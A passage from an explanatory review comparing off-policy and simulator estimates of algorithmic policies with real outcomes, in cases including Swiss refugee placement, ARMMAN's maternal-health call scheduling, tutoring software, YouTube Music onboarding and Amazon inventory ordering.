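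Fitting one model to all the small towns would reduce this error, because the towns would share an estimate of how much English matters. The reply's newer models do this and the 2018 models did not, which may be one reason the newer models' scores are lower.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Bansak and colleagues were defending a method they had invented, in a project with philanthropic funding, and Bastani and colleagues recommend their own alternative. These interests matter more when there are many reasonable ways to analyse the data. The reply doesn't mention an analysis plan fixed in advance, but it does report all ten sets of results, including the unfavourable ones.

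### The Swiss trial

In September 2026, many of the same researchers reported what they believe is the first randomised trial of algorithmic refugee placement, in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026). Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly gave each case (a family or a single person) either the algorithm's recommendation of one of Switzerland's 26 cantons or a random recommendation that followed the same quotas. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which kind it was. Officers followed about 97 per cent of recommendations.

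The main analysis covered 2,000 cases. Adults in the control group worked in 22.3 per cent of the months in their first three years, and the algorithm's recommendations raised this share by 2.2 percentage points (interval 0.05 to 4.33). The effect grew over time, and after 36 months the share of cases with at least one adult in work was 5.2 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 9.2).

The researchers' stake matters less here than in the reply because they chose the main outcome and the analysis before they received any employment data, and that data came from official registers. The main result is only just statistically significant, but it changes little under five other methods of analysis.

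The trial found that the algorithm raised individual employment in the 36th month by 4.6 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 8.5), compared with the 11 points that the 2018 study had predicted for a similar outcome. The 2018 estimate didn't hold for the version Switzerland used, but the winner's curse is not necessarily the reason. The trial balanced nationalities across cantons, so the algorithm couldn't send more people of one nationality to the cantons where they did best. It also had to place cases one at a time, with data on fewer characteristics. The pandemic disrupted the labour market soon after the trial began.

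A fairer test compares the trial's result with the gain the model predicted for the placements it recommended. For people placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points in months worked, and the trial found 3.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 6.7. These results show no sign of an inflated score, though the interval includes gains as small as about a third of the prediction. For 2020 and 2021, the model also predicted a gain, but the trial found no detectable effect. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which they had listed as a risk in their plan. They had not planned to compare the two periods, however, and the evidence that the effects differed is moderate (p = 0.039 with adjustment for background characteristics, 0.070 without).

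The Swiss model had no data on education or work experience and chose among fewer locations, so it had fewer chances to pick a location because of a prediction error. The good match in later years therefore doesn't show that the American estimates are accurate.

The trial also doesn't settle whether competition for jobs affected its results. Each group had its own set of places, so the algorithm couldn't take a good place from someone in the control group. But both groups looked for work in the same cantons. If a well-matched refugee took a job that another job seeker would otherwise have found, the results include the gain but at most part of the loss.

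The control group's records would also have suited off-policy evaluation unusually well, because a computer had drawn the group's recommendations at random. By chance, 8.5 per cent of its 999 cases, or about 85, went to the canton that the algorithm would have recommended. With 26 cantons, weighting those cases would give an effective sample size of about 38 and a standard error of about 8 percentage points for employment after 36 months. The trial's standard error was about 2 points, small enough to detect a gain of 5 points.

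## Programmes where the check was followed by real outcomes

The Swiss refugee trial is one of the few cases where a predicted gain can be compared with the gain real people got. In a complete comparison, an analyst fixes the policy and estimates its value from records not used to choose it. The agency then runs that policy and measures the same outcome against the same alternative. Most of the cases below lack at least one of these steps, and some policies, such as the best-slot rule for Kilkari's health calls, were never run.

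### Calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, runs mMitra, a service that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22 per cent of women drop out within three months. Health workers phone some women to encourage them to keep listening, but can reach only a few hundred a week. From April 2022, a system called SAHELI chose which women they called. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) review the five-year project in *Decisions and Deployment* and report that it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers.

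SAHELI's simulator is a small model of behaviour in which a woman is either engaged or not engaged each week. She counts as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The model uses details such as her age, income and education to predict her chance of being engaged next week, with and without a call, for each of the two states she could be in now. The system turns these four probabilities into a priority score called the *Whittle index*, which is the smallest reward for not calling a woman that would make that choice as good as calling her. The women with the highest scores get that week's calls.

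Developers trained the model in two ways. *Two-stage learning* makes the predictions as accurate as possible and then calculates the scores. *Decision-focused learning* adjusts the model to raise an off-policy estimate of what the resulting calls would achieve, even if the predictions become less accurate.

A less accurate model can lead to better choices. Suppose a health worker can call only one of two women. A call would raise the first woman's chance of being engaged from 20 to 50 per cent and the second's from 60 to 80 per cent, so the first should get the call. One model predicts a rise from 25 to 45 per cent for the first woman and from 57 to 82 per cent for the second. Each prediction is within 5 points of the truth, but the model favours the second woman because her predicted gain is 25 points and the first woman's is 20. Another model predicts a rise from 40 to 70 per cent for the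 first woman and from 75 to 90 per cent for the second. Its predictions are off by 10 to 20 points, but it correctly favours the first woman, with a predicted gain of 30 points against 15.

Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training before any trial, using the 2021 log in which health workers had called women in a fixed order. They set aside three groups of about 640 women for testing and allowed 18 calls a week for seven weeks, or 126 calls. The two-stage model made more accurate predictions, but its off-policy estimate was only about 15 extra messages heard, no better than calling women at random, compared with 50 for the decision-focused model. The decision-focused model also did better in a simulator fitted to the same data.

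A trial followed in 2022. *Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma, Mate and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first real-world study of decision-focused learning. The researchers trained both models on five weeks of records from 19,944 women. Only 3 per cent of the weekly records followed a call, so a model could fit the records well while learning little about the effect of a call. The researchers then divided 9,000 other women into three groups of 3,000. One group got no calls. The other two each got 300 calls a week for six weeks, with a different model choosing whom to call in each group.

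The outcome was *engagement drops*, the sum over all weeks of how far engagement had fallen below its starting level. The control group had 1,765 drops by the end of the study. Compared with this group, the decision-focused policy prevented 560 drops and the two-stage policy prevented 181.

Each policy used 1,800 calls, so these results work out at 0.31 and 0.10 extra weeks of engagement per call. The earlier off-policy estimates work out at 0.40 and 0.12 extra messages per call. The two sets of figures are surprisingly close, which is encouraging, but much of the match may be luck. They come from different women, and the researchers had retrained the models in between. The trial also called 10 per cent of each group every week instead of 3 per cent, which should lower the average benefit per call as health workers move down the list. As noted earlier, the formula that Wang and colleagues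 print can't be used to distinguish between policies on the 2021 log, so the reported difference presumably comes from a different calculation.

The developers trained the decision-focused model to raise its off-policy score, so the score isn't an independent check on that model. The trial is evidence that training on the score led to useful calls, which would be unlikely if the score were unrelated to the real effect of calling. The trial doesn't show that the score would be accurate for another policy, or that the agency could have skipped the trial.

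The decision-focused policy's advantage over the two-stage one is also less clear than the totals suggest. The decision-focused group did significantly better than the control group and the two-stage group did not, but that alone doesn't establish a difference between the two policies. If the usual 5 per cent threshold applied and all the comparisons were about equally precise, their standard error was between 92 and 286 drops. The gap of 379 drops between the policies would then be between 1.3 and 4.1 standard errors.

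The two-stage method had done better in a pilot the year before. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) followed 23,003 women for seven weeks and compared the method with calling women in a fixed order and with making no calls. The health workers did not know which group a woman was in. Two-stage calls cut engagement drops by 32 per cent compared with no calls (p = 0.044), while calls in a fixed order cut them by 5 per cent. In the 2022 trial the same method cut drops by about 10 per cent, even though a much larger share of women got calls. The populations differed, but such a large difference in results suggests that one trial of this size gives only a rough idea of a policy's value.

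Listening to messages is also only a means to better health. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) pointed out that nobody had yet linked AI-scheduled calls to what mothers did. A later study enrolled 34,453 women and compared those who got a call because a decision-focused algorithm picked them with women in a control group whom it would have picked. Interviewers tried to survey 3,024 women and reached 1,554. According to Verma and colleagues, the score for still taking calcium pills after the birth rose from 0.244 to 0.306 (p = 0.041), and the score for knowing the baby's birth weight rose from 0.766 to 0.836 (p = 0.008). They also count a rise for iron pills as significant, although its p-value was 0.098. The survey covered various health topics, so one or two results like these could be chance. The comparison measures how a call affects the women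 the algorithm picks, not whether the algorithm picks better than another rule would, which is what an off-policy estimate is for.

### Tutoring software

Educational software is well suited to off-policy evaluation because it can choose exercises at random and record the probability of each choice. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) was an early success. The researchers worked on Refraction, an online game in which children split laser beams to practise fractions. Many players gave up early, so the researchers wanted a policy that would keep each child playing by choosing which concept came next. The game made this choice at six points.

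The log came from children for whom the software had chosen concepts at random. The researchers fitted many models of the players, derived a policy from each, and estimated each policy's value by per-decision weighting. They did not self-normalise the weights because they considered the resulting bias unattractive when the stakes are high. They divided the log by date instead of at random, so that a policy suited only to one period, such as a school holiday, would score badly on the others. Each policy's score was its gain over random choice in the same period.

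As in the Indian programme, the most accurate model did not give the best policy. When the researchers increased the number of hidden states in one kind of player model from 5 to 20, it kept getting better at predicting the behaviour of players outside the training data, but the estimated value of its policy peaked at 10 states and then fell. The larger models were probably using their extra capacity to capture details of play that did not affect which concept should come next.

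Mandel and colleagues gave the best-scoring policies to 2,000 new players. The adaptive policy scored 32 per cent higher on a measure of concepts completed than both random choice and an order designed by experts. The live test was independent, because these players were not in the log. The estimates were less independent, because the researchers had used them to decide which new models to build, so the estimates for the best-scoring policies may be too high (the winner's curse). The study is therefore good evidence that off-policy estimates can pick a better policy, at least with six decisions and random logging, but weaker evidence that they accurately predict the size of the gain.

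Logs like this are rare, and developers often test a teaching policy on simulated students instead. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, warn that this can overestimate how well a new policy will perform, especially if developers use the same student model to produce and evaluate it. They propose testing each policy in several simulators built on different assumptions about learning. The table illustrates this with invented test scores out of 10.

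| Policy | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing order of exercises | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Optimised in simulator A | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Optimised in simulator B | 6.7 | 7.3 | 6.5 |

The three simulators' predictions agree for the existing order because the developers fitted them all to records of it. A developer with only simulator A would choose the policy that scores 8.1, but the other two simulators predict that it would do worse than the existing order. The policy from simulator B has a smaller predicted gain, but it beats the existing order in all three simulators.

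Doroudi and colleagues applied the matrix to a fractions tutor and to a concept-learning task. They conclude that it could have identified one policy that may not help real students and another that may. Two cases are too few to tell how often it would be right. The matrix needs no importance weights, so it can be used even if the log contains no examples of the new policy's actions. But it still relies on simulators, and if they all leave out boredom, for example, they will all overrate a policy that repeats the same kind of exercise.

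Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, used both a simulator and a log. Their software taught children aged about 9 to 12 to calculate volume, with an animated guide that answered each message with a hint, a leading question, encouragement or a simple acknowledgement. The researchers first used simulated children to choose settings for the learning algorithm, and found that a couple of hundred simulated children were enough to learn a small policy. In the real study, 269 children used the guide while the algorithm updated its policy, but performance had not settled by the end. The researchers think this was mainly because they kept recruiting from new places, which made the children's starting scores vary over time.

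That study also produced a log with known probabilities, from which the researchers derived a second policy. They tried 108 combinations of training method and settings. For each, they split the log in half ten times, trained a policy on one half and scored it on the other by self-normalised weighting. The winning method imitated the average behaviour of the first policy, which changed over time. A policy this close to the log is the easiest kind to evaluate. In most of the splits, the new policy's estimated score was higher than the original policy's.

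A follow-up experiment randomly assigned children to either the second policy or a version of the software with no guide and no story. Among the 35 children analysed, test scores out of 8 rose by 0.70 points with the guide and fell by 0.22 without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.281), with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of about −0.5 to 2.3. The 12 children who had started with scores of 0 to 2 seemed to benefit more, but that result was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. An experiment would need about 390 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points, the guide's advantage in the first study.

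A larger experiment of the same design would still not have tested the off-policy estimate, because the estimate compared two policies for choosing the guide's replies, while the experiment compared having a guide with not having one. To test it, Ruan and colleagues would have had to run both policies side by side.

More recently, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) learned teaching policies from four large sets of tutoring-system logs, without simulating students, in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*. Their policies choose how hard the next exercise should be for a student of a given ability. A wrong answer earns no reward, and a right answer earns a larger reward the harder the exercise was. The aim is to give each student the hardest exercises they can solve.

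They also evaluated the policy that would be best according to a *Rasch model*, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the exercise's difficulty. The Rasch model serves as a very simple simulator here, so this is a direct example of checking a simulator-trained policy. The table shows the results for one dataset, Assistments2009, on students held out from training.

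| Policy | Rasch model's own score | Self-normalised weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tutor | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Best according to the Rasch model | 0.787 | 0.537 | 0.623 |
| Trained on the self-normalised score | 0.658 | 0.686 | 0.693 |

On Assistments2009, the Rasch model predicted that its highest-scoring policy would beat the existing tutor by 21 per cent. Estimates from the log instead showed the policy doing worse than the tutor, by 16 per cent with self-normalised weighting and by 3 per cent with the doubly robust estimator. On the other three datasets, the same kind of policy beat the existing tutor on the model's own score and on both estimates from the log. The model's predicted success rates were also off by an average of 0.11 on Assistments2009, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 on the other datasets, which gave independent reason to doubt the simulator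 where the log estimates contradicted it.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The average weight for this policy, found by dividing the plain weighted estimate of 0.440 by the self-normalised one, is 0.82, when it should be close to 1. The existing tutor gave students of all abilities exercises in a narrow range of difficulty, so the log contains little evidence about a policy that uses a wider range.

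On the remaining datasets, the best learned policies had self-normalised scores 22 to 39 per cent above the existing tutor's. No students have used any of these policies, so these figures can't be compared with real outcomes. They also call for caution because Girard and colleagues estimated each student's ability from all of that student's answers, including the ones being scored and later ones. A tutor choosing the next exercise doesn't have that information, and using it lets the outcome influence the information the policy uses to choose. The score is also higher when exercises are well matched to students, which may or may not lead to more learning.

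### A music service's simulated users

Companies can launch a policy and measure the result within weeks, which makes it easier to test a simulator. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, simulated new users of YouTube Music. When people join, the service asks them to pick artists they like from a list. Live experiments are risky because a poor list can put people off and each person joins only once.

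The simulator consisted of two neural networks trained on records from an earlier policy. One generated a new user's musical tastes, based on what real users had listened to in the weeks after joining. The other predicted whether a user with those tastes would select each artist and whether they would continue. The simulated users interacted with the service's actual software, so the test included everything else that affects what people see.

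The researchers simulated a new policy that prioritised artists a user was likely to select. They also ran a live experiment, and after the launch they compared the simulated results with those from real users. The table shows the change from the old policy, with 95 per cent intervals, for one region and one type of device.

| Source | Users | Artists selected | Artists viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
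| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | About 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

This comes closer than the other cases to an independent test of a prediction. The simulator had learned only from the old policy, and the researchers then compared its predictions for the new one with the same two outcomes in real users. Both predictions were within 0.25 percentage points of the real results. The result for artists viewed is more impressive because the launch data rule out a change of zero. They do not rule it out for artists selected, so a forecast of no change would also have been consistent with the data. The launch figures compare users before and after the change, so they measure its effect only if nothing else altered users' behaviour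 in the meantime.

The simulation result was the simulator's own score, without weighting or correction from real outcomes, so it was not an off-policy estimate in that sense. Hsu and colleagues note that simulating more users doesn't reduce the error in the model itself. They attribute the good match partly to the new policy's similarity to earlier ones, and they don't expect the same accuracy for a radically different policy.

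The researchers also used the simulator to choose a setting that balanced popular artists against variety. They simulated nine values and compared each with the one in use. The best value increased the number of artists selected by 2.35 per cent, plus or minus 3.3 points. If all nine were equally good, chance alone would produce a best result of roughly 2 per cent. In a large live test, the gain for that value was only 0.79 per cent. The winner's curse would explain the smaller gain, but the live result was too imprecise to confirm this.

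The simulator ranked three of the values in the same order as the live test did for artists selected. A random ranking would match one time in six, and the differences between the three were well within the margins of error. The simulator got the order wrong for artists viewed. It predicted the largest increase, 0.75 per cent, for a value that lowered the number by 0.29 per cent in the live test.

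Comparisons of this kind will expose a policy that the simulator overrated, but not one it underrated, because developers will drop that policy without a live test. Hsu and colleagues therefore recommend running live tests of some policies that look poor in simulation. These results date from 2024 and come from small networks trained on one narrow task, so they are little guide to language-model simulators of people.

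### Amazon's stock orders

The last of these comparisons is about products rather than people, but it has unusually good data. *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, by researchers at Amazon, looks back at two policies the company had used to decide how much stock to order. The first ran for a year on about 20,000 products, chosen at random, and the second for three months on about 100,000.

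The simulator replays real past customer demand, prices and delivery times, and works out what stock the policy would have ordered and when it would have arrived. Its estimate of total weekly deliveries was off by an average of 13.2 per cent in the first deployment and 11.8 per cent in the second. The table shows how well it matched individual products in the first deployment. A slope of 1 means the simulated amounts were on the right scale, and R² measures how well they followed the differences between products and weeks.

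| Quantity | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Amount ordered | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Deliveries | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Stock held | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Sales | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The simulator predicted sales nearly perfectly, since they depend mostly on the replayed demand. It was least accurate on orders, which the policy itself decides. The researchers suggest that practical constraints may have changed some orders before they went out. If so, the policy that ran differed slightly from the simulated one. The same can happen in a public programme when caseworkers override a recommendation.

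Even so, imperfect simulated data about the new policy produced better forecasts than real data about older policies. The researchers trained one model on simulated deliveries under the new policy and another on real deliveries under older policies, then tested both on what happened after the new policy began. In the first deployment, the simulator-trained model's average error was between 12 and 15 per cent, depending on how far ahead it forecast, compared with 15 to 16 per cent for the other model. In the second, its error was between 9 and 15 per cent, compared with 25 to 28 per cent. Adjusting the forecasts with the first few weeks of real results reduced the error further in some cases, with the largest drop from 9.4 to 6.9 per cent.

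These forecasts are a fair test, because the researchers kept the later results out of the training. But they predict delivery volume, not the policy's profit, so the study doesn't check an estimate of the policy's value. The method also assumes that demand hardly depends on what the company orders. Random assignment let the researchers test this, and they found small but statistically significant differences in demand and delivery times between the two groups of products. A job centre has no equivalent of demand to replay, because it needs to predict how clients will respond to coaching.

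The simulator matched real outcomes more closely for products under the new policy than for the others, but part of that gap comes from a real difference between the policies. Simulating the old policy for the products that used it would show how much of the gap is simulator error.
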